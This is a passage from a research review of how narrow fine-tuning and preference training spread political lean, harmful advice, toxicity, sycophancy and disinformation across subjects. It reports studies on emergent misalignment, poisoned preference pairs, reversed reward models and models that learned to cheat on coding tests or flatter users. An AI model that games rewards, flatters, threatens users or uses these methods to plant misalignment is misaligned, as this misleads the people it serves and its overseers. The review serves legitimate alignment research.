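The balanced answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right, by an average of 0.05. Relative to the balanced model, the right-leaning model therefore moved only 0.15 and the left-leaning one 0.25. Graham and colleagues suggest that even balanced economics is to the right of GPT-4.1's usual answers. The size of this effect varies greatly between tests, as the table shows.

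| Measure | Original GPT-4.1 | Right-leaning | Balanced | Left-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning choices in 159 forced choices | 70% | 42% | 59% | 86% |
| Closeness to Democrats minus closeness to Republicans | 0.047 | 0.008 | 0.034 | 0.072 |
| Political Compass, economic axis (−10 is far left) | −8.4 | −4.0 | −3.5 | −10.0 |
| Extremity on prompts about hard-right views (0 to 1) | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

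The balanced model falls between the two partisan models in the forced choices and in the comparison with OpinionQA survey answers, as expected. But on the Political Compass it is slightly to the right of the model trained on right-leaning answers, and the balanced and right-leaning models are equally extreme on 85 prompts designed to elicit hard-right views. The right-leaning content of the answers therefore can't be the main cause of the results on these last two measures.

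The shared academic style may be a cause. An answer in dry technical prose may address a provocative question that GPT-4.1 would normally decline or criticise. When the researchers had the economics answers rewritten in a conversational tone, the average shifts fell to −0.13 for the right-leaning set, −0.02 for the balanced set and +0.16 for the left-leaning set. But style doesn't explain everything, since the right-leaning and left-leaning answers had the same style and moved the model in opposite directions.

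The balanced control matters even more in a replication on Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model. By the judge's ratings, the balanced answers moved Gemma further right (−0.06) than the right-leaning ones did (−0.04), while the left-leaning answers moved it left (+0.09). Without the balanced set, the researchers could have mistaken a general effect of training on economics for the effect of a right-leaning viewpoint. In forced choices, however, the right-leaning answers had a larger effect (−0.18) than the balanced ones (−0.07).

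### Musical taste

Economics is close to politics, so Graham and colleagues also tried music. They used 100 casual questions, such as whether the model preferred country music or hip-hop. One set of answers favoured country and the other favoured hip-hop, pop and indie music. Neither set mentioned parties, politicians or policies.

On several tests, the country set had a larger effect than the right-leaning economics answers. It moved GPT-4.1 from −8.4 to +3.4 on the economic axis of the Political Compass, and from −8.1 to +6.1 on the social axis, where positive scores are authoritarian. On a German voting-advice questionnaire, training on the country set changed the party the model agreed with most from the Greens to the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the Bundestag.

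The answers did contain some hints of cultural values. In the country set, answers about what music to play for children recommended "real songs with real instruments" and lyrics that "aren't filthy". A model could associate such remarks with social conservatism even without the reference to country music. Six language models from different companies sorted the music answers and the forced-choice test options into left and right without seeing the researchers' labels. They matched those labels 92% of the time. The association is therefore common among language models, although people might not make it as consistently.

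Another pair of music datasets had a less consistent effect. One set expressed a snobbish preference for classical music, and the other an open attitude to popular music. The classical set moved GPT-4.1 right on personal relationships (−0.18) but left on the environment (+0.09). Graham and colleagues think the model infers what sort of person would give the training answers, and a snobbish music professor is not clearly on the left or the right. They did not examine the model's internal features to test this explanation.

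Some of the spread may involve simpler associations between words. The models trained on right-leaning economics more often chose right over left, and clockwise over anticlockwise, in questions about physical directions, such as which way to stir a pot, where a political outlook is unlikely to matter. Across 160 such questions, the share of right-coded answers rose from 47% to 54%, and it fell to 42% after training on left-leaning economics.

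### Mixing in neutral data

Developers rarely fine-tune a general-purpose model only on economics. Graham and colleagues tested whether a more varied dataset would prevent the spread. They added 200 everyday and coding questions, with answers from the original GPT-4.1, to the 200 economics questions.

The mixture almost eliminated the average rightward shift, which fell from −0.20 to −0.02 and remained significant in only two of the ten categories. The leftward shift fell only by half, from +0.20 to +0.10, and remained significant in all ten. The researchers suggest that GPT-4.1's existing leftward lean makes a rightward shift easier to dilute.

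Because the added answers came from GPT-4.1 itself, half of the training data taught the model to keep answering as it already did. This resembles the penalty in preference training for straying from a reference model, though it works through examples instead of a term in the objective. The researchers tried only one ratio, so it is unclear how much neutral data it would take to remove the shift to the left.

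Data that researchers did not design to be one-sided can also have this effect. Fifty answers written as advice for human resources departments, with an emphasis on diversity and inclusion, moved GPT-4.1 left on other subjects about 90% as much as the left-leaning economics answers did. Human-written question-and-answer pages from think tanks also produced shifts in the expected directions, −0.07 for right-leaning organisations and +0.11 for left-leaning ones. These pages were openly about policy, so they are a weaker test of whether the effect spreads to other subjects.

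### Sports teams that did not predict politics

Models fine-tuned on opposite training sets do not always develop opposite political stances. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct separately on two sets of answers to the question "What's your favorite sports team?" One set contained 99 answers naming teams from the American South, and the other contained 98 naming teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first set to make the model more conservative and the second to make it more liberal.

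Each model then rated its agreement with nine political positions on a scale from 0 to 9. Both fine-tuned models' ratings differed from the original model's, but usually in similar ways and without a consistent political lean. Both supported the right to bear arms, usually a conservative position, more than the original did, but they also supported abortion. The original model rated its support for Immigration and Customs Enforcement at 5, while both fine-tuned models often rated it at 0.

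Many of these ratings may not reflect stable opinions. When Terry asked the models to explain their more unusual answers, they sometimes contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense. For example, the Southern model sometimes gave gay marriage a 1, and in one case explained that marriage equality is a basic human right. The training may have taught the models to state opinions in general, because every example had a definite answer to a question about preferences. It may also have made them less coherent.

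Several things could explain why this result differs from the one for music. The music answers were sentences that often gave reasons, while the sports answers were only team names. Terry did not check whether Qwen associated the teams with political sides, and it is unclear from the study whether the coastal set excluded Southern states with a coast, such as Florida. The learning rate was also 20 times the one Graham and colleagues used for Gemma, which may have damaged Qwen. With nine questions and no neutral training set for comparison, the study cannot distinguish between these explanations. It does show that a change in political answers after narrow fine-tuning is not enough to establish that a model has inferred an ideology. The change must also depend on which side the training data favoured.

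### Testing whether preference pairs spread in the same way

Graham et al. and Terry used only SFT. Bhatia et al. and Agiza et al. studied preference training, but they tested their models on much the same political subjects they had trained them on. None of these studies shows whether a preference for one side on economics would spread to criminal justice or cultural taste.

A political stance learned from preference pairs could spread more or less widely than one learned through SFT. Suppose a right-leaning and a left-leaning answer each score 0.9 for academic tone, but score 0.8 and 0.2 for favouring free markets. SFT on the right-leaning answer makes both its tone and its viewpoint more likely. If the two answers form a preference pair, they differ by zero in tone and 0.6 in viewpoint, so the training signal applies only to viewpoint. This could remove the side effects of style and leave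 a clearer ideological signal, which would spread further. However, DPO can tie a preference closely to the wording of its training pairs, which might keep the effect narrow.

The penalty for diverging from the reference model offers limited protection. In DPO, the loss compares the policy with the reference model only on the training pairs, and in RL, the penalty applies only to the policy's answers to the training prompts. If all the prompts are about economics, neither method directly limits changes in what the model says about criminal justice.

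The economics data from Graham and colleagues would suit a direct test, because every question has a right-leaning and a left-leaning answer. Researchers could train one model with DPO to prefer the right-leaning answers and another to prefer the left-leaning ones, then compare both with models trained by SFT on the preferred answers alone. A third DPO model, trained on the same pairs with random labels, would show the effect of the training when the labels don't consistently favor either side. Repeating each run several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

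The comparison would also have to allow for how strongly each method changes the model. In the SFT experiment, training on right-leaning answers produced a shift of −0.26 on new economics questions and −0.20 on other subjects, so the shift on other subjects was about 77% as large. For left-leaning answers, it was about 83% as large. If DPO produced similar percentages, with opposite shifts from opposite labels, the effect of preference pairs would spread about as far as that of SFT examples. If DPO changed only the answers on economics, its effect would be narrower. A similar check could use the synthetic pairs from Bhatia and colleagues, training on ten of the topics and testing on the eleventh.

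RL would need an additional test, because a political preference could spread to other subjects through either the reward model or the policy. A reward model trained only on economics might give higher scores to right-leaning statements about criminal justice. If the RL prompts included criminal justice, the policy would then receive a direct reward for those statements. If the prompts covered only economics, the policy itself would have to generalize the preference to other subjects. Researchers could distinguish these cases by scoring statements on other subjects with the reward model before training the policy.

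Even a clear result from synthetic pairs would not show what happens with human votes. People also choose responses for their length, tone and accuracy, so votes from conservative and liberal raters would usually give a weaker political signal than pairs in which the same political side always wins.

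## Training on hostile or harmful preferences

Preference pairs can favour hostile or harmful answers, just as they can favour one political side. Research covers several problems that are easy to confuse. An answer has a hostile tone if it insults, threatens or belittles the user. It has toxic content if it contains abusive or offensive language, whoever the target is, and researchers usually measure this with an automatic detector. It gives harmful advice if following it would harm the person who did so.

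Harmful advice can be polite. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, give the example of a 27-year-old with $11,000 of credit-card debt and a new employer that matches retirement contributions. The harmful answer calmly recommends putting off the contributions until the debt is gone, which would forfeit a match worth several thousand dollars a year. A toxicity detector would not flag this answer. An answer full of insults can also contain sound financial advice. A finding about hostile language is therefore weak evidence about harmful advice, and vice versa, unless the study measures both.

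### Toxicity in ordinary preference data

LMArena users often voted for toxic answers when the alternative was a refusal, but in HH-RLHF, toxic answers were rejected more often than chosen. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) scored the dataset's answers with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector whose scores run from 0 (not toxic) to 1. They found that 5.7% of the chosen answers and 8.6% of the rejected ones scored above 0.5.

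They then trained three Pythia models and Llama-7B on about 100,000 of these pairs. Each model went through SFT on the chosen answers, followed by either PPO or DPO. To measure toxicity, they used about 1,200 sentence openings that tend to attract toxic endings and had the models complete each one five times. They took the worst score for each opening and averaged these scores. Toxicity rose slightly after SFT and fell again after PPO or DPO, so the overall change was negligible.

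The researchers' explanation is that SFT imitates all the chosen answers, including the toxic ones, while the comparisons used in PPO and DPO usually favour the less toxic answer.

The same training had a much larger effect on another kind of harm, agreement with stereotypes about demographic groups. When the models were asked whether they agreed with stereotyped statements, the share of "yes" answers rose from under 40% to over 80%, mostly during SFT. A toxicity detector would miss this change because the word "yes" is inoffensive on its own.

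HH-RLHF contains toxic answers by accident, but people can also plant unwanted pairs on purpose. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) found a log-linear relationship between the share of planted pairs and their effect, mainly in models trained with DPO.

### Emergent misalignment

Harmful training data can also affect behaviour far outside its subject. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used SFT to train models on coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The models then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers now call this emergent misalignment.

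The models differed from a jailbroken model, which simply becomes more willing to fulfil harmful requests. The broad misalignment did not appear when the requests in the training examples gave an innocent reason for wanting insecure code, such as a computer security class.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment from code to advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. Then they fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set.

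Each copy answered 44 unrelated prompts, and an answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical actions. Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects made the model misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one copy trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

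### Reward models that prefer harmful advice

These experiments used SFT. Puri and Prakash tested whether preference pairs have a similar effect on a reward model. They used two leading open reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one built on Llama 3.1 8B and the other on Qwen3 8B. They fine-tuned each on 1,000 pairs about either medicine or personal finance, with the harmful answer labeled as chosen.

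The researchers took several steps to make harm the main difference between the answers. A language model wrote the sound and harmful answers in separate passes so that it would not exaggerate the contrast. The harmful answers were slightly shorter on average than the sound ones and contained about as many hedging words. Half of the harmful answers recommended something dangerous, and the other half discouraged something necessary. The users in the prompts never stated a plan or a belief, so a reward model could not learn to favour agreement with the user instead of harm.

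As a control, Puri and Prakash fine-tuned each reward model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was marked as chosen. They tested every version on 799 new pairs in eight domains: medicine, finance, careers, home safety, law, relationships, sport and computer security. A different language model wrote the test pairs, so a reward model could not do well just by recognising the style of its training data.

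The table gives the share of pairs in which the harmful answer scored higher, along with accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

| Reward model and test | Original | Politeness control | Medical harm | Financial harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, eight advice domains | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Llama, open-ended questions | 0.5% | 0.1% | 16.9% | 36.9% |
| Llama, RewardBench 2 accuracy | 83.8% | – | 78.5% | 79.0% |
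| Qwen, eight advice domains | 0% | 7.3% | 91.5% | 95.7% |
| Qwen, open-ended questions | 1.1% | 0.6% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
| Qwen, RewardBench 2 accuracy | 77.9% | – | 74.4% | 74.8% |

(The paper also gives 95.5% for the Llama model trained on financial harm, but its results for the eight domains average 97.6%.)

The preference for harmful answers spread to every domain. Training on the medical pairs had the weakest effect on relationship advice, where the Llama model still scored the harmful answer higher in 55% of pairs. The medical pairs did not determine how the models should score legal or sports advice, so the models could have learned to favor harmful answers only in medicine. Instead, they reversed their scoring of advice in general.

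The open-ended test used eight questions from Betley and colleagues' work on detecting emergent misalignment, with 100 new answer pairs for each. The effect was much smaller here and varied widely between questions. After financial training, the Llama model preferred the harmful answer in 90% of pairs for the question about a husband and 68% for the one about making a quick buck. The average was 23% for the other six, which include questions about what the model would do as ruler of the world and which historical figures it would choose. The first two questions resemble requests for advice, so the reward model seems to have learned to favour bad advice more than malice in general.

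A developer could easily miss the change, because the Llama model lost only about five points on RewardBench 2 and still outscored the unmodified Qwen model. Even on the benchmark's safety questions, it lost only 6.6 points after financial training, falling to 89.8%, and 11.0 points after medical training, falling to 85.3%. Those questions evidently contain too little of the plausible bad advice that the models had learned to prefer.

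### How the scores reversed

A reward model's score is w · h, the last layer's weights applied to the model's features, which here come from the final token of the answer. In terms of angles,

r = w · h = |w| · |h| · cos α

where α is the angle between w and h, treated as directions in space. An angle below 90° gives a positive score, and a larger angle gives a negative one. Fine-tuning left w almost unchanged, and the length of h also stayed nearly the same, so the scores changed almost entirely because the angles did.

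The table shows the average angles for the Llama model on the eight domains. The scores follow from the formula and the lengths that Puri and Prakash report.

| Version | Angle, sound answers | Angle, harmful answers | Score, sound | Score, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.9° | 92.8° | 30.1 | −7.0 |
| Politeness control | 89.9° | 91.1° | 0.1 | −2.9 |
| Medical harm | 90.0° | 89.0° | 0.0 | 2.6 |
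| Financial harm | 90.3° | 88.9° | −0.8 | 2.8 |

After any of the three kinds of training, the model represents sound and harmful answers almost identically at the final token. The angle between the representations of the two answers in a pair fell from 27.6° to about 4°, and the gap between their scores shrank from 37 points to about three. This also happened in the politeness control, so harmful content can't be the cause.

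The second change, a small rotation, occurred only with harmful training data. It moved the harmful answers about one degree closer to w than the sound ones, which was enough to reverse their order.

Compression came before the reversal. After 10 of the 63 training steps, it had removed about 70% of the Llama model's original separation between sound and harmful answers, but the model trained on medical harm still preferred the sound answer in 92% of pairs. Puri and Prakash point out that this does not prove that compression is necessary for the reversal. Researchers could test that by adding a penalty that keeps the original gap in score from shrinking and checking whether the preference still reverses.

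If compression does make a reversal easier, even harmless fine-tuning could weaken a reward model in a way that benchmark accuracy would not reveal. The politeness control still ranked most pairs correctly, but by an average of three points instead of 37, so a smaller disturbance could reverse its ranking of a pair.

The smaller gap does not make the harmful models safe to use. At a beta of 0.1, an average advantage of 2.6 points would multiply the odds of the harmful answer by almost 200 billion in the optimal policy. The harmful answer would then be more likely than the sound one, even if the reference model had made it a million times less likely. Actual training would probably stop well short of the optimal policy, and Puri and Prakash did not train a policy with their reward models. They also used only one developer's reward models and ran almost every experiment only once.

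### The same pairs with SFT and DPO

Puri and Prakash also trained the underlying language models on the same pairs, using SFT on the harmful answers alone and DPO (with a beta of 0.1) on the full pairs. A language model has no score to compare, so they measured how often the harmful answer had the higher average log probability per token.

| Starting model and training data | Before training | SFT | DPO | Reward model |
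|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, medical harm | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 87.6% |
| Llama, financial harm | 24.8% | 56.1% | 71.2% | 97.6% |
| Qwen, medical harm | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen, financial harm | 22.5% | 47.4% | 30.9% | 95.7% |

The researchers conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than language models to this kind of reversal, but the comparison is less direct than it appears in the table. DPO trains the model to raise the chosen answer's probability relative to the reference model by more than the rejected answer's, which doesn't require the chosen answer to become the more probable of the two.

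Suppose the sound and harmful answers each have 200 tokens, with average log probabilities of −1.00 and −1.20 before training and −1.05 and −1.15 after DPO. The sound answer still has the higher average, so the researchers' measure counts it as preferred. But its total log probability has fallen by 10, while the harmful answer's has risen by 10. At a beta of 0.1, the harmful answer's implicit reward is therefore two points higher, which corresponds to an 88% chance of it being preferred under the Bradley–Terry model. Measuring the implicit reward would give a fairer comparison with the separate reward models.

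The trained models' written answers are more informative. A GPT-4.1-mini judge rated between 1.2% and 8% of the SFT models' answers to the open-ended questions as misaligned, but none of the 800 answers from DPO models. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, so DPO may still have had a small effect.

For Llama, DPO therefore changed the relative probability of existing answers more than SFT did, but SFT had more effect on new answers. A likely reason is that the DPO loss can fall without the harmful answer becoming more probable. If the harmful answer's log probability drops by 1 and the sound answer's drops by 3, the loss falls as much as if the first had risen by 1 and the second had fallen by 1. The SFT loss, by contrast, falls only when the harmful text becomes more probable. The study did not check whether DPO lowered the probability of both answers.

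Similarly, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Art of (Mis)alignment* that DPO with unsafe answers as the chosen ones changed models less than odds ratio preference optimisation, which adds training to imitate the chosen answer.

The internal changes also differed between methods. In the Llama language model, DPO moved the representations of sound and harmful answers further apart, from 19° to more than 50°. Reversing a preference therefore does not always require compression, though compression may matter in reward models.

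### Rewarding wrong answers with reinforcement learning

In RL, the model learns from scores for its own answers rather than by imitating harmful ones. Wang and colleagues tested whether scores alone can cause emergent misalignment. They trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini on coding tasks and on questions about health, law and car maintenance. A language model grader was instructed to reward inaccurate answers or, in the coding tasks, insecure code. In a control, the grader rewarded accurate answers instead.

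Nearly all the models learned to earn close to the maximum reward. Those rewarded for wrong answers became more misaligned and less coherent as training continued. The researchers therefore tested each model at the last point at which fewer than 5% of its answers were incoherent, and still found substantial misalignment in many of the domains.

This result makes it less likely that the models in the SFT experiments had merely copied a misaligned author. A single score carries far less information than a text of several hundred words, which could contain many traces of the model that wrote it under instructions to be wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify" because the model already has an internal representation of it.

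The researchers repeated the RL experiment with a version of o3-mini without safety training, and it became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version. In the equivalent SFT experiments with GPT-4o, safety training made no meaningful difference. They hypothesize that the starting model matters more in RL because RL trains on the model's own answers.

Later work on open-weight models fits this explanation. According to Puri and Prakash, Jørgenvåg, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that RL caused stronger misalignment than SFT on the same number of samples, but only after a short round of SFT had solved a "cold-start problem". They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to one prompt. In its usual form, the strength of the training signal for an answer is

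advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If all eight answers in a group are accurate and the grader rewards only inaccurate ones, every answer scores 0 and the model learns nothing. If one answer is inaccurate and scores 1, its advantage is 2.6 and that of each of the other seven is −0.4. A short round of SFT can get the model to give its first few inaccurate answers, which RL then makes more common.

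Jørgenvåg and colleagues also found that plausibly harmless rewards were enough to produce misalignment. Other researchers have reported misalignment in models that learned to cheat on coding tests.

In both studies, the reward came from a language model following written instructions. A reward model trained on preference pairs could have the same effect, since the policy receives only a number in either case. But a reward model that gives high scores to harmful advice may also give them to some harmless habit, and the policy could learn that habit instead of giving harmful advice. Training a policy with Puri and Prakash's reward models would show which happens.

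### From bad advice to a toxic character

Wang and colleagues studied GPT-4o's activations to find out why the effects of training on bad advice generalize. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on these activations and selected the 1,000 features whose activity increased the most after SFT on wrong answers. They then added each feature to the original model's activations to test its effect.

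Ten features strongly controlled misalignment, and the most effective was one the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour. It was active in every misaligned model they examined, including those trained on advice with no abusive language.

A second kind of evidence came from o3-mini's written reasoning. Before the model was rewarded for wrong answers, this reasoning often referred to its role as ChatGPT. Afterward, it sometimes mentioned a different character, such as a "bad boy persona". Wang and colleagues think that narrow training on bad answers makes the model more likely to act like a type of character it learned about in pretraining, one that behaves badly on other subjects too.

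This is the best available evidence of a connection between harmful advice and toxicity. It shows that calm, wrong advice can activate a feature associated with toxic characters, though it doesn't show whether rude but accurate answers would activate the same feature and lead to harmful advice.

The change is fairly easy to undo, at least in this setting. After training on insecure code had made a model misaligned, fine-tuning it on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment completely.

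### Similar effects from harmless data

Some harmless datasets have similar effects, so a toxic character cannot explain every case. *Position* (2026) argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence. In its results, a GPT-4o mini judge rated 5.9% of coherent answers as misaligned for a model fine-tuned on aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% for one fine-tuned on scatological preferences. For comparison, the paper cites a rate of 4.0% from earlier work on openly misaligned code.

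The absolute numbers are small, 54 and 47 answers. Of the first model's 1,200 answers, 282 failed a fairly low threshold for coherence, so some of the misaligned answers may come from general damage to the model. A judge can also mistake strange or crude answers for malicious ones, especially with scatological data.

Puri and Prakash's control does not separate the effect of harmful content from the effect of reversing a strong preference. The original Llama reward model scored sound advice 37 points above harmful advice, and the training labels reversed that preference. On politeness, by contrast, the model was nearly indifferent, choosing the politer answer in 40% of pairs. The control therefore shows only that mild, harmless training does not reverse the preference for sound advice. Researchers could separate the two effects by reversing a strong preference unrelated to harm, such as the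 preference for answers that address the question. If that also made the model favour harmful advice, the cause would be the reversal and not the harmful content.

### Direct tests of hostile tone

A direct test of the effect of hostile tone would use pairs of answers with the same facts and recommendations, one rude and one polite. Researchers would train one model to prefer the rude answers and another to prefer the polite ones, then rate the tone and content of their answers to unrelated questions separately. Separate ratings matter because rudeness alone may lower a single alignment score. Few published studies use a design close to this one.

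The politeness control is half of such a test, because no version was trained to prefer the less polite answer. Rewarding politeness in medical answers raised the preference for harmful advice from 0% to 9.5%, and to 19.4% when the researchers trained all of the Llama model's parameters instead of small added components. But politeness may not be the reason. The politer answers were also 29% longer, contained 37% more hedging words, and were often less specific. The harmful answers in the test set also contained more hedging words than the sound ones.

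Research on warmth also suggests that changing a model's tone can affect the content of its answers. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that tuning models for warmth raised their error rate by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by 11.0 points when the user had stated a belief. These results can't establish that training for rudeness would make models more accurate, or at least more willing to disagree, since any narrow training might increase errors.

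*Reverse Constitutional AI* (2026) uses toxic preferences more directly. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs in which the chosen answer was more toxic and more coherent than the rejected one. When they trained a policy with this reward alone, it over-optimised and its answers became meaningless, so they added a mechanism to stabilise training. This shows that preference pairs can teach a reward model to favour toxicity. However, the aim was to generate toxic text on demand, not to test whether a model trained on toxic answers to some questions becomes hostile or harmful on others.

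The most detailed measurements of hostility towards users come from SFT. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for datasets of about 150 ordinary-looking examples that would give a small Qwen model one of eight unwanted behaviours. One was threatening the user, openly or by hinting at power over the user's files or accounts. The test has 96 prompts, ranging from everyday requests to messages insulting the model. Before training, the model made no threats.

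Threats were among the hardest behaviours to produce with harmless-looking data. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how clearly it showed the behaviour. In the main search, the average score was between 0.01 and 0.04 for threats and two other difficult behaviours, compared with 0.16 to 0.22 for the remaining five. The search found hundreds of datasets that led to threats, but as few as three answers with even a faint sign of a threat were enough for a dataset to count.

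Ye and colleagues also tried to pass hostility from one model to another through innocent-looking text. They told a model to be threatening, had the model answer about 52,000 everyday prompts, and removed every answer that revealed the instruction. When the model wrote answers of normal length, only 251 passed the filter, even after the researchers relaxed it. A hostile model's text is usually easy to recognise, which should help developers who check their data for it.

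Another of the eight behaviours was reacting emotionally to a hostile user. It was easier to produce, but its definition includes despair and endless apologies as well as anger and insults, so a model could score high without being hostile. In one example, the trained model responded to criticism by apologising over and over.

The search deliberately avoided hostile training data, so it shows how rarely harmless text leads to threats but doesn't test the effect of rude or insulting examples. Preference pairs may also differ from SFT examples in how often harmless text leads to threats. Ye and colleagues describe work by Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), who selected pairs from an existing preference dataset by how strongly each correlated with a target concept. No single pair had to express the concept openly, but together the selected pairs could give a model an evil persona. Removing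 rude and toxic answers from a preference dataset would not rule out an effect like this, because it depends on which pairs are in the dataset and which answer is preferred in each.

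## Rewards based on approval or on flawed tests

A reward can teach hostile or partisan behaviour even when it measures something else. If a campaign rewards a model only for the votes its messages win, and attacks on the other party win votes, training will make attacks more common. In the same way, a chatbot trained on its users' approval can learn to flatter them, and a coding model trained to pass tests can learn to pass them without solving the problem.

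Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact condition for this. Let g(y) be 1 if answer y has some trait and 0 if it does not. When a policy reaches the optimum of the RL objective, the share of its answers with the trait has changed by

Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

Here the covariance and Z, the average of exp(r/β), are both taken over the reference model's answers. (Shapira and colleagues' β is the inverse of the β used here.) The trait becomes more common if it tends to occur in answers with a high exp(r/β), whatever the developer meant the reward to measure.

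Suppose 5% of a model's sales pitches contain an invented product detail, and these pitches earn a reward 0.5 higher than the rest because customers like them. The optimal policy invents details in 8% of its pitches at a beta of 1, and in 89% at a beta of 0.1.

A trait can also spread even when it earns less reward on average. Suppose nine out of ten flattering answers score 0.2 points below a candid one, and the tenth scores 0.8 points above it. At a beta of 1, training makes flattery slightly less common. At a beta of 0.1, the few high-scoring answers outweigh all the others, and flattery becomes much more common.

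### Messages written to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competition for an audience has such side effects. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini then simulated 20 audience members with different biographies, who commented on both messages and chose one.

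The researchers used two training methods. The first was rejection fine-tuning on the messages that most of the audience chose, including the reasoning the model wrote before each message. The second, which they call text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. The models were instructed to stay truthful throughout.

Training usually made the messages more successful. With text feedback, Qwen's social media posts beat the untrained model's 57.5% of the time, and Llama's campaign statements did so 54.9% of the time. GPT-4o then checked messages about new products, candidates and articles for five kinds of problem. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem, before training and after rejection fine-tuning (RFT) or text feedback (TF).

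| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen RFT | Qwen TF | Llama before | Llama RFT | Llama TF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
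| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |

Most of the rates rose, but the paper emphasizes relative increases, which make some of the changes sound larger than they are. With text feedback, Qwen's social media disinformation rose by 189%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49, while Llama's fell by 29%. Qwen's populist rhetoric rose by only 12.5% with rejection fine-tuning, but that was a slightly larger increase in percentage points than the rise in its disinformation.

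The abstract also combines results from different models. The 4.9% gain in vote share came from Llama trained with text feedback, while the 22.3% increase in disinformation and 12.5% increase in populist rhetoric came from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning. In sales, rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's misrepresentation from about nine pitches to 15 but improved its success by only 0.08 percentage points, so the extra false claims were not a trade-off for better sales.

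The increase in populism is about what selection would produce. If 26.7% of messages are populist and the audience prefers the populist message in 58% of mixed pairs, 30% of the chosen messages will be populist. Selection can't fully explain the increase in Qwen's social media disinformation. Even if the audience always preferred the false post, choosing the preferred post from each pair would raise the rate from 1.7% to only 3.3%, assuming the model started at the same rate on the training articles. Rejection fine-tuning raised it to 4.0%, so either chance or some other effect of the training must have contributed.

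Rewarding a model for winning votes can make its text partisan. In one campaign statement, the untrained model called the candidate a defender of the Constitution, but after training it wrote that the "radical progressive left" was attacking the Constitution. El and Zou count populism as misalignment because it often oversimplifies issues and divides people, though they acknowledge that it can express genuine public sentiment. Their measure of disinformation also includes fairly small errors, such as a post that gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78.

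The results partly depend on the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment but described audience members by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of with a biography. Populism again rose by an average of 19% and misrepresentation by 18%, relative to the untrained models. Election disinformation did not change on average, unsafe encouragement fell slightly, and social media disinformation rose in only one of the four trained models.

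El and Zou had people choose between product descriptions. In 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), participants preferred the description from the Llama model trained with text feedback, about as often as the simulated customers did. The researchers also labelled 100 messages by hand. GPT-4o's checks mostly matched their labels, but missed four of the ten messages they considered unsafe encouragement.

However, no real voters or social media users took part, and El and Zou point out that they might recognise an invented claim and punish it. Each rate is an average of three rounds of checking by GPT-4o, which does not show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training. The increase in populism is the best supported of the harmful effects because it appeared in both models, with both methods and both audiences.

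### Approval from users and raters

Users may reward a chatbot for agreeing with them, which can make it sycophantic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided much of the early evidence for this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, where they found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. Claude 1.3, one of the five, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged its answer.

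To see whether human preferences reward sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features. They used these features to predict which answer the raters had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

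Optimising for these preferences had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. Some kinds became more common during Claude 2's RL training, but the model was already sycophantic when RL began, so the researchers concluded that pretraining and SFT had probably contributed.

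Shapira and colleagues explain how these effects can go in either direction. Only pairs in which one answer agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it can teach a reward model to prefer agreement or correction. If P is the chance that raters prefer the agreeing answer in such a pair, the average gap in reward is

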